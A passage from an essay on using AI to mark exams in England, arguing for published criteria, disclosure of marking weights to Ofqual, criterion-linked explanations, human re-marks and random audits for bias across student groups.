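Students should get the criteria before any exam, whether a person or a machine marks it. Disclosure does little harm here, because a student who learns to meet good criteria has usually learned the subject. Exam boards in England already publish past papers for this reason. They should give the exact weights of a marking engine to Ofqual rather than to students, because learning that longer answers earn more marks doesn't teach a student the subject. They should also drop any feature they would be embarrassed to publish.

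A language model can write a convincing explanation of why an essay got 14 out of 20, but studies have found that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached the mark. Zerilli and colleagues argue that this objection holds AI to a double standard, because human markers cannot fully explain their thinking either. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that human decisions are reliable because of the institutions around them. This reply is stronger for exams than for most decisions, because examiners already train together on a shared mark scheme, boards monitor their marks, and another examiner can review the result. A useful explanation would tie each mark to a criterion and a passage in the answer, so that the student or her teacher could check it without trusting the model.

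For a final exam, the student is also owed a human re-mark. Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads Ofqual, told MPs that the current appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). This is a serious problem if the reviewer has to judge whether the software's reasoning was sound, but a much smaller one if an examiner marks the script afresh without seeing the software's mark. Boards would then have to keep enough trained examiners to do this, which reduces the savings from automation but also protects the expertise they need when the software fails.

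Re-marking on request mainly helps students who know they can ask. Exam boards that use AI to mark scripts should therefore also have examiners re-mark a random sample and check whether the differences between the AI's marks and the examiners' vary across groups of students. For a practice quiz, the marking criteria and a teacher who will answer questions are enough.

None of this would have helped Maya, who had no exam script. Ofqual offered dissatisfied students an exam in the autumn, which would have let her prove her ability, but too late for a university course starting in September or October.
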